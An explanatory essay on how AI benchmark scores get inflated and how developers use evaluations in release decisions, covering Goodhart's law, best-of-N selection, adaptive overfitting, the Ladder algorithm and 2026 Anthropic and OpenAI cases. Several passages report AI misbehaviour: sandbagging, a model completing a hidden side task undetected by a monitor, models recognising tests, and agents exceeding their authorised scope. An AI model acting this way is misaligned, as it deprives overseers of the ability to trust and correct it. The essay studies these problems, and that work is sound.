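# AI benchmarks as development targets and grounds for release: score inflation and independent verification

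## One test score, two uses

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems or judge a single one. Developers run benchmarks throughout a model's development to see whether a change has helped. Often a team picks a benchmark result as a success criterion, a target by which others will judge its work. Once the model is finished, the developer may cite the same result as a ground for releasing it to users.

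Getting either use wrong now has serious consequences. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review from the European Commission's research centre, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to score well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. They also point out that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in its accuracy and security requirements for high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

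### From task set to published number

People make choices at each step that leads to a published score, starting with the task set. Each task pairs an input, such as a question or a photograph, with the output that the test's designers count as correct. The next step is to run the model in a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and collects its answers. If the task is to name the object in a photograph, the harness does little. If the task is to repair a large program, the harness determines which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it can still read and when it must stop, so the same model can score quite differently on the same tasks in two harnesses.

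The scoring rule turns each answer into a mark, for instance by comparing it with a stored answer or by running the code the model wrote. The score is the average mark over all tasks. The developer then decides which score to report, including which version of the model it comes from, how many attempts the model gets per task, and how many runs to do first.

### Formative and summative evaluation

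Evaluators of school teaching encountered the double use of tests about sixty years ago. American schools and publishers had put millions of dollars into new textbooks, and evaluators compared the new courses with the old ones only after publication. According to *Evaluation In Instructional Design* (2012), many students had learned very little, and several leading evaluators thought someone should have found this out sooner.

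The philosopher Michael Scriven responded in 1967 with the terms "formative" and "summative" evaluation. Scriven (1972), in *Die Methodologie der Evaluation*, the German version of his 1967 essay, calls an evaluation formative when its results stay inside the institution developing a curriculum and are used to improve the curriculum. An evaluation is summative when its results go to outsiders, such as school officials who must decide whether the finished curriculum is enough of an improvement over the alternatives to justify its cost. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven’s Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, repeat the evaluator Robert Stake's analogy that a cook who tastes the soup is doing formative evaluation, while the guests who taste it are doing summative evaluation.

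Clinton and Hattie insist that the difference lies in the purpose, and that any test can serve either one. A benchmark can therefore move from the development team to the launch announcement without a change to any question, and the score will not show that its use has changed.

Scriven was arguing against the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who held that evaluation does the most good while a course can still be changed. As a counterexample, Scriven cited a set of successful but racist primary-school reading books from the late 1950s, which stayed in schools until a summative evaluation went against them. He also advised projects to keep their formative and summative evaluators separate where they can, because an evaluator who comes to share a project's aims easily loses the independence needed for an objective verdict.

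Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, a 2026 essay from Stanford University, applies this distinction to AI. A benchmark works as a compass when a team can use it to tell which of two models is better, and as a certificate when it justifies trusting a model in some real setting. It can serve as a compass for years without ever being fit to serve as a certificate. Koyejo separates who acts on the score (the builders, or an outsider deciding whether to trust the model) from how they read it (as a direction, or as an absolute level), which people tend to conflate. In his account, the usual failure is migration, where people produce a score for one purpose and then use it for another without new evidence that it is good enough.

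The two uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. A team that misreads a development score loses a training cycle, but releasing an unready model because it scored well enough harms users who had no part in the measurement. Koyejo concludes that development can rely on a rough signal, even a partly gamed one. Scriven would have disagreed. Clinton and Hattie quote his later warning that sloppy formative evaluation spoils the corrections a project makes along the way and is likely to send it in the wrong direction. Koyejo's reply, in effect, is that a development error reaches users only if the evaluation before release fails to catch it. That is a good reply if the release decision rests on a separate test. If it rests on the same benchmark that guided development, the final check has the same fault as the signal it was supposed to correct.

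### Order, level and the rebuilt ImageNet

When a benchmark score guides development, the better model should get the higher score, but it hardly matters whether the top model scores 60 or 90. The level has to be meaningful when the score is used to justify a release, because a release threshold, or a claim that a system makes one error in twenty, refers to the number itself.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, showed how far these two properties can diverge. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had by then competed for almost a decade, many of them tuning their models on the same test images. This raised the worry of adaptive overfitting, in which researchers who repeatedly consult one test set's scores may fit their choices to that set's peculiarities. To check, Recht and colleagues built a second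 test set from new photographs on Flickr, the original source, uploaded in a similar period. They mixed these with images from the old test and showed them to paid online workers in grids of 48, with instructions modelled on the original ones. They then selected 10,000 new images that the workers had picked about as often as the old ones, and tested a decade's worth of image models on them.

Every model did worse on the new test, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 83% to 72%. The ranking barely changed. The top model fell to third place, the fourth rose to first, and AlexNet, a famous early network, stayed in 64th. If a regulator had required 75% accuracy, at least thirty of the models would have passed on the old test and none on the new one.

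The drop looks like proof of overfitting, but Recht and colleagues argue that it mostly isn't. They split the difference between the two scores into three gaps: an adaptivity gap (the old score was too high because researchers had fitted their models to it), a distribution gap (the new images differ systematically from the old) and plain sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error comes to about one point either way, far too little. If overfitting were the cause, the later models, which came out of more rounds of tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old. They gained slightly more. Across all models the relation was close to a straight line:

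new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Repeating the exercise on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images, gave an even steeper slope of 1.69. That leaves slightly harder images as the leading explanation, and a further experiment supports it. The team made two more versions of the test from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled, but favoured images that more of the workers had picked. On the easiest version, the models scored on average 2 points above their old results, while on the version closest to the original they scored 12 points below. This 14-point range came from a detail of how people had chosen the pictures, so a score of 83% depends on that choice as well as on the model, even if nobody has overfitted anything.

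The ImageNet result, often cited as reassurance for builders, supports less than they would like. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting might have cost all the models about the same number of points, which their method could not detect. They also suggest that overfitting stayed low because researchers were choosing among rather similar models, trained by similar methods on one fixed training set. That is no longer true of language models, whose developers each assemble their own training data, much of it from a web on which test questions circulate. Some developers also do more test-task training (training on material that resembles a test's tasks) than others. Koyejo notes that the ImageNet result does not extend to such cases, in which the ranking itself can be wrong.

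A benchmark's ranking of models also becomes less reliable when the leading models' scores are close together. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, summarise a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which barely separated the top models any more. They also report that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The ImageNet history shows that a ranking can survive years of heavy reuse, but somebody still has to check whether the ranking on a given language-model benchmark has survived.

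### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) takes as its starting point, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more pressure people will be under to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law, and in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) credits Campbell with noticing the problem first.

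Neither law describes a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and each needs a different remedy.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of choosing by a noisy measure. A team that picks the top scorer among twenty similar models has probably picked a lucky one. If a score is true ability plus random noise, and the two are normally distributed with variances τ² and σ² respectively, then a model's expected lead over the average in true ability is τ²/(τ² + σ²) times its lead in score. With a standard deviation of 2 points for ability and 1 for noise, a model that scores 5 points above average is expected to be 4 points better than average. Every imperfect measure is subject to this effect, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest of the four types of Goodhart to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the noise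 can correct for it.

The harm depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. *On Goodhart's law* shows that the harm stays weak when the distribution is normal. When huge discrepancies are more common than huge merit, the top scores can become a sign of low merit. A scoring bug that lets a model pass every task without doing any would create a huge discrepancy.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its relation to the goal no longer holds. On an exam with a few mistakes in its answer key, a rise from 50% to 80% reflects learning, but a model has to reproduce the mistakes to get from 97% to 100%.

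In the causal variant, someone raises the score by a means that does not affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who drills pupils in test-taking. Similarly, an AI developer can drill a model in the multiple-choice format, which raises its score without adding to its knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives another example. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic grader can learn to favour length, and a team that selects by its scores ends up with longer answers of the same quality.

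Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, such as a vendor that learns which test a customer will use and tunes its model to that test alone. The model itself could also be the second party. The 2022 paper did not test this possibility because its models were too weak to manipulate a grader, but it warned that later models might be capable of it.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online essay, objects that the scheme's "adversarial" variant covers too much to be useful and that the regressional variant is hardly what the original law was about. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that a suspicious score is only a symptom, and that naming the variant requires evidence of the mechanism behind it. Both points are fair, and the four names work best as a list of things to look for.

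### What a score is made of

For measuring the damage, a simple sum is handier than the four names:

score = ability + test-specific gain + chance error

Ability here means what the test is meant to measure, expressed on the test's own scale as the average score the model would get over a great many fresh tasks that require the same skill, in any format. Test-specific gain is anything that raises the score on this test but would not carry over to those fresh tasks, such as memorising answers, practising the question format or exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule. Chance error comes from which tasks the test happens to contain and from randomness in the model's answers, and it is larger than many people expect. For a model that scores 70% on a 200-question test, the usual 95% margin is about 6 points either way.

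A model with an ability of 70, a test-specific gain of 4 points and 2 points of luck scores 76. If the team had committed beforehand to publishing this one run, the 2 points would be random error, which would average out over many reports. If the team published the highest of ten runs, the luck would not average out, because picking the highest run favors good luck in every report. Score inflation is therefore the test-specific gain plus the part of the chance error that remains because of selection.

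"Ability" always refers to tasks of a particular kind and difficulty, which the definition leaves out. The new ImageNet test had a slightly different kind of task. If its photographs really were harder, the models' lower scores on them don't show that the old scores were inflated. A single score also isn't enough to separate the three terms. That requires a second measurement that shares the ability but lacks the suspected gain, for instance a score on new questions written after the model was trained.

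### Tests by the result a developer wants

Developers want high scores on tests of useful abilities such as coding or mathematics. On tests of dangerous abilities, such as how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer who wants to release the model hopes for a low score, so errors that lower the score now work in the developer's favour. A clumsy harness or a half-hearted effort to bring out what the model can do will lower the score without making the model any safer. Reporting only the lowest of several runs also understates the model's ability, because scores vary by chance. Eriksson and colleagues mention research in which people deliberately made models underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging. Ranking models is not much help in deciding whether to release one, because a new model can be less dangerous than a rival's and still be unsafe. That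 decision requires an accurate absolute score.

Tests of conduct measure how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or tells the truth. The developer wants good behaviour, so the model's conduct with ordinary users replaces "ability" in the sum. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the improvement counts as test-specific gain.

A more capable model can also be less safe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, observe that OpenAI's GPT-5 surpasses its early predecessor GPT-2 in knowledge and coherence but may be less safe, since it could produce dangerous material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 166 relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, which record how often a model fails but not how severe the failures are or how often they would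 occur in real use.

Results for an older model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, give an idea of how much a refusal rate omits. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hateful content, which most readers would call about equally good. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of requests the model did not refuse by how often such requests occur in a collection of real conversations, and got roughly 1 expected failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hateful content.

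## How test results enter a decision to release a model

Before a refusal rate can inform a release decision, someone has to decide which failures matter, how many are too many, and what to do if a model has too many. The leading AI developers have set out their answers in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger precautions are required. It concerns what a model could help someone do in the world, which no test measures directly, so using test scores to judge whether a model is above or below the threshold requires a series of choices.

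### Who decides at each step

The developer writes the thresholds its own models are judged against. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the model summaries on its Transparency Hub explain (Anthropic, 2026). A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Another threshold concerns AI that could replace large groups of leading researchers or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic can also revise all of these thresholds. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic review of the dangers from its models, lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons among the company's recent policy changes. Thresholds written long before the models they apply to will need correcting, so a revision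 need not be suspicious, but the company is still changing the standard for its own models.

The developer's evaluation staff then choose tests to represent each threshold. They cannot ask a novice to build a real weapon with a chatbot's help, so they use substitutes: automated question sets, exercises in which people plan part of a project with the model, and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how good that help is. The staff also decide how much testing a model gets. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess weapons risks in Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model it released in October 2026, because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.

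The staff also choose the cut-off that determines whether a result is above or below the threshold. They must judge whether the test measured the model's full ability, since a dangerous ability can go undetected if elicitation is weak or the model recognises the test.

That reading informs the choice of safeguards but doesn't fully determine it. Anthropic placed both Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but gave Opus 5.5 broader protections than Sonnet 5.5. The protections on Opus 5.5 also limit biology research that could be used for good or harm.

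Anthropic's management made the final decision to release a model in early 2026, according to *Claude Opus 4.6* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the company's releases at length. One team tested for specific abilities, another team criticised its findings, and the findings and criticism went to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, then decided "whatever he wants", as Mowshowitz puts it. Outside organisations helped with some of the testing but, on this account, made none of the decisions.

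Finally, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and the company's judgement of its risks. The company's own staff also write the card, so they choose which evidence readers see and in what order.

### The findings on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and published its *System Card* (2026) the same day. The card's four main risk findings combine measurement and judgement in very different proportions.

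Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, because the model is broadly as capable as earlier models that it already treated this way. It did not need a new score to reach this finding. It had treated the earlier models this way as a precaution. Writing about Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from the start of September, Anthropic admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold, but it still applied the stricter safeguards.

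On novel weapons, Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1, and the decision rested on the expert red team's reports. The experts found that the model struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area failed to notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce human experts and therefore fell short of CB-2. This is a judgement about the quality of help, and another panel might weigh the same faults differently. Unnoticed errors, for instance, are a serious handicap for a team without specialists but matter much less to a team that has specialists and wants to work faster.

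The finding on AI research has the most numbers behind it. Anthropic built an internal test from real engineering problems that its staff had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. The 29-point gap is too wide to be due to chance. In July, Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, meaning that models had reached the top of the scale, and that the company was going on "vibes". The new test partly answers that complaint because it leaves room for higher scores. However, the 85% is Anthropic's belief about how a hypothetical model would score, and the finding depends on that belief being right.

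Anthropic also looked at its own pace of work and found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. For outside support it cites METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR (2026) had remote access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and ran five difficult tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic calls METR's findings consistent with its own. METR's evidence does support Anthropic's finding, but METR states that the work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold".

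Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting in ways its developer did not intend) as "low" and refers readers to the August *Risk Report* for the argument. That argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. Test results are relevant to some of these claims, but the rating is not a score calculated from those results.

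Even clear test results need interpretation. Anthropic gave its models an assigned job and a harmful side task, and checked whether they could finish the side task without an automated monitor catching them. The monitor almost always caught Opus 5.5 when it could read the model's reasoning, the step-by-step thinking that the model writes out before it acts. When the reasoning was hidden, the model finished the side task undetected 49% of the time on one test. Anthropic relies on the first result because its monitors read the reasoning in practice. This is reasonable as long as the written reasoning remains a good guide to what the model does.

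The rating had been "very low" until August. Anthropic raised it after models misbehaved during cybersecurity testing in ways that no scoring rule covered. These incidents made the company less certain of its assessment.

Other unfavourable results had no threshold attached. Anthropic gave its models 61 forbidden requests for help with hacking, ten times each, while they worked as coding agents without the extra safeguards of its products. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time, Sonnet 5.5 85.2% and Mythos 5.1 88.5%. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 also did worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, on requests about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic reports both weaknesses in the summary at the front of the card, and it released the model. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), leads its safety claims with another result, the best score of any model so far on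 Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour across thousands of simulated scenarios. All of these numbers may be accurate, but Anthropic decided which of them to present as a ground for release.

### Newer cards and borrowed findings

In its later cards for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reused much of the reasoning from the card for Opus 5.5. On the company's capability index, which combines many tests into one number, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93, below Opus 5.5's 169.12. Since Opus 5.5 had not crossed the upper thresholds, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not either, and it reasoned the same way about Haiku 5.5.

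Clearing models by comparing them with the strongest one saves a lot of testing, and it is sound if the benchmarks rank the models correctly. In the ImageNet experiment, rankings held up better than any other property of benchmarks. But a ranking doesn't measure how capable the models are. If the experts who examined the strongest model underestimated it, Anthropic's decision to clear each of the others rests on the same mistake.

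The newest card covers Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on demanding scientific tasks, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again put the model below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but he asks how high the numbers would have had to be for Anthropic to decide otherwise. Without such a threshold, the staff can describe each new result as a modest improvement on the last, however large the total change.

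Mowshowitz rejects the finding on AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially by as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues that, after this estimate, the company cannot confidently deny that it has reached the threshold. The estimate concerned a different internal model, although he considers it reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. If the estimate applies to Mythos 5.2 at all, its central figure is just below the doubling that Anthropic looks for, with a substantial chance that the true figure is above it. The finding therefore depends on whether Anthropic must show that the model is below the threshold or a critic must show that it is above. When Anthropic was unsure about CB-1, it treated its models as above the threshold, but it treated the uncertain case of AI research as below.

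### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI acted cautiously when it was unsure how to classify GPT-6 Astra. The company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a High level and a more severe Critical level. On 7 August 2026, as Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. By 1 September OpenAI was more certain, and in *Path to Astra*, a post from that month, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

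OpenAI began to release the model two days later. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The most severe rating in the framework therefore changed the terms of the release without preventing it. Whether that was prudent depends almost entirely on how well the restrictions work. Capability tests don't measure this, so somebody has to test the safeguards separately.

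OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, meaning that it did things its instructions did not permit. The remedy used for the previous version, a filter on users' requests, would not obviously have helped, because it does little about a model that oversteps on its own initiative.

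The decision is good evidence that developers don't run safety tests only for show. A bad result led OpenAI to stop a release that was weeks away, in a month when rivals were launching new models. The decision is weaker evidence that tests can bind a developer. Tests would do so only if the developer said in advance which result would count as a failure and what would follow, and if someone else had the power to enforce this. OpenAI ran these tests itself, decided what the failure meant, and can still release the model later on its own judgement.

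It also had other reasons for caution. Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and according to Axios a senator had opened an investigation into the breach. Outsiders can't tell whether a company held back a model because of its test results or because it already no longer wanted to release it. A case in which managers wanted to go ahead and a test result prevented them would be informative. Embedded evaluators and audit laws are attempts to give outsiders some influence over such decisions.

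### Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. This was close to a binding rule. On paper, a bad test result required the company to build the necessary safeguards or stop.

Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same test result can now lead to a pause one year and a release the next, depending on rivals' progress, which is unrelated to how dangerous the model is. Anthropic itself estimates how large its lead is.

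The role of thresholds changed too. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new version of the policy. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's card, the company now focuses less on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. It publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, and when a new model is significantly more capable than the others, it must discuss how that model affects the previous report. The required response to a worrying result therefore includes an explanation, whereas under the old policy it could have been a halt.

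Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the new version of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. One argument for flexibility is that if the most careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may take the lead, leaving the world no safer.

The other argument is that a rule requiring a developer to stop above a threshold needs a test that can show whether a model has crossed it, and Anthropic was running out of such tests before it changed the policy. According to Mowshowitz, when the company assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it could no longer use its usual methods to rule out that the model had reached the next threshold for autonomous AI research. It went ahead based on a survey of its own employees. A strict rule does not constrain much when its key input is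 the opinion of the people who built the model. The obvious reply is that the failure of the tests was a reason to build better ones, or to treat the model as above the threshold until they existed, as Anthropic did with CB-1, rather than to weaken what happens after a bad result. The argument about competitors is harder to dismiss, though it supports a common rule for all developers at least as well as it supports discretion for one.

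### What practitioners report

Few outsiders have watched a frontier developer decide on a release, so the available interviews are with people in related work. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing*, interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. They were comfortable using scores to compare models, but scores helped them rule out a deployment more often than approve one, and a high score was not enough for approval. The academics mostly accepted public benchmarks as a measure of research progress. People in product and policy work often found that a test did not resemble their intended use closely enough, and some built their own internal tests.

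The study has clear limits. All the interviews took place in September 2024 with people in the United States, 16 of the 19 were men, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and referrals from earlier participants. Those interviewed included a nurse, a venture capitalist and several doctoral students, and the study does not identify any of them as someone who approves the release of a frontier model. Their unwillingness to deploy a model on a good score alone is still a useful comparison. For a dangerous ability, a good score is a low one, and Anthropic required less evidence there for Haiku 5.5, placing it below CB-2 based on automated tests and a comparison with stronger models.

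For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia, between November 2025 and January 2026. Those in industry said that safety evaluations informed important decisions at their companies, but they described relying on red teaming, records of how people used the product, and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. Several did not know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. One participant, with more than ten years of experience, saw no clear consequence of a good or bad score on a safety benchmark, except that a good one lets a company say "oh, my product is okay". Another hoped that such benchmarks could hold AI developers to account, but had found many of them lacking and worried that they give a false sense of safety.

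Five people recruited through the researchers' networks and social media cannot represent an industry. Their benchmarks also covered subjects such as bias, toxic language and mental health, for which the frameworks described here set no capability threshold. People who build tests for weapons, hacking or AI research might give a different account, because a bad result on those tests at least obliges the developer to respond.

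## Choosing the best result from many attempts

Picking the highest of several scores favours those raised by luck. A developer usually has many to pick from because it has trained several versions of the model, run each more than once and tried different prompts and software.

### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose a developer trains 27 versions of a model, all with a true score of 1,200 on some leaderboard. Each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, so about two thirds of the versions score between 1,190 and 1,210. On average, the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is about 2 standard errors above the mean. The top version will therefore score around 1,220, with the extra 20 points due to luck.

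This bonus grows slowly with the number of attempts. With the same standard error, the best of two versions scores about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15 and the best of a hundred about 25. Limiting a developer to ten attempts instead of 27 would remove only a quarter of the bonus. Halving the standard error would remove half but require four times as much test data.

In practice the versions differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer of 27 will score about 28 points above the average, but only about 14 points above it on a second, independent test. The honest procedure is to choose a version with one test and report its score on another.

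### Adaptive overfitting

Developers can inflate a score much further if they use earlier results to decide what to try next. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains why statisticians would ideally keep a test set in a "vault" until the end of an analysis. Once a model's design depends on earlier test results, the model is no longer independent of the test data, and the usual guarantees about the score's accuracy no longer apply.

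Let n be the number of test items and k the number of models that someone tests. If that person fixes all k models before seeing any score, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Solving for ε shows that the largest likely error grows like √((log k)/n). For 400 models and 1,000 items, there is a 95% chance that every score is within 7 points of its true value. With 4,000 models, the margin is still less than 8 points.

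When later models depend on earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k/n), which is far worse. Blum and Hardt (2015) prove this in *The Ladder* with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. For example, on a test of 1,000 yes/no questions, the attacker fills in 400 answer sheets by flipping coins and submits them all. The scores scatter around 50%, and the attacker keeps the roughly 200 sheets that scored above 50%, which average 51.3%. The attacker then answers each question with the majority answer from the kept sheets.

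This final sheet scores about 64% because it gives the majority answer to each question. On a typical question, 102.5 of the 200 kept sheets are expected to be right, with a standard deviation of about 7, which puts the right answer in the majority that often. On fresh questions, the same procedure still produces random guesses, so the score falls to 50%.

The best single sheet of the 400 would have scored only about 55%. If the attacker submits 1,600 sheets instead, the best single sheet still scores about 55%, but the majority vote reaches about 76%. Only the last submission, the majority vote, uses earlier scores, and that is enough to inflate the score. A development team does something similar, usually in good faith, when it tries many small changes and combines those that raised the score.

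### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell entrants less. The organiser of a competition sets a margin, for example 1 percentage point, and handles each submission in this way:

1. Score the submission against the hidden answers.
2. Compare the result with the entrant's best published score so far.
3. If the new score is better by more than the margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
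4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Against the Ladder, the coin-flipping attacker can no longer tell a sheet that scored 51% from one that scored 49%, because the Ladder usually returns the old best score for both. Perhaps six of the 400 sheets set a new record, and a vote among so few gains very little. The general proof also uses the fact that the published score rarely changes. With a margin of 1 point, it can improve at most about 100 times, which limits how much the entrant can learn about the answers. Blum and Hardt show that the error then grows no faster than the cube root of (log k)/n, and that no method can guarantee better than √((log k)/n).

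They tried the attack in a simulation with 4,000 hidden labels. On a leaderboard that reported every score to five decimal places, random guesses appeared to do far better than chance, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from luck alone. Their practical version of the Ladder needs no preset margin because it requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference between two submissions. To see whether this would hurt honest entrants, they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, which hosts prediction competitions, and found that the ranking barely changed.

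The Ladder is weaker against an entrant with several accounts, because the entrant can collect separate replies for each one. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Why reused tests often hold up

The √(k/n) formula describes what a determined attacker can achieve, but ordinary competitors do much less harm. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard throughout a competition, but Kaggle bases the final ranking on separate data. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the public scores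 a remarkably good guide to the final order, and its authors say they were "deeply surprised" by such results.

Results are more mixed for automated searches for the best training settings. A search can choose settings that score better on the validation data but do worse on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) calls this overtuning and found at least some of it in about 40% of searches.

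Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for the mild results. If researchers only check whether their latest model is well above the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Overfitting is also harder when each question has many possible answers. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, suggest estimating an upper limit on overfitting from how much information it would take to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has missed everything since the benchmark appeared. A short description leaves little room for details fitted to the test.

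This offers little reassurance about a score in a launch announcement. Kaggle entrants know that hidden data will decide the prize, so fitting their models to the public leaderboard could cost them money. A developer that announces a benchmark score often faces no such second test. Many current benchmarks are also small. Arora and Zhang note that machine learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand items. GPQA Diamond, a popular set of difficult science questions, has only 198.

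Moritz Hardt, who devised the Ladder with Blum, has since written a book on benchmarks, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). It says that statisticians advised locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and argues that they drove progress although they shouldn't have worked. The book's abstract also sets out the critics' case that benchmarks invite gaming and that researchers may overfit to them over time. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises his present view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", which is much less optimistic than the Kaggle results alone would suggest.

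### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has no fixed list of questions. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. The method assumes that each model's votes are an unbiased sample. That assumption fails if a developer can test many versions and publish only the one that scored highest, partly by luck.

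Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that developers could test many private variants of a model on Arena without having to publish the results. They combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. From January to March 2025, they also collected thousands of head-to-head comparisons from Arena to identify models being tested under false names. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Reka, a small startup, had one, and the academic labs had none. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

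To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four rival models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who is free to publish the higher score gains from the noise.

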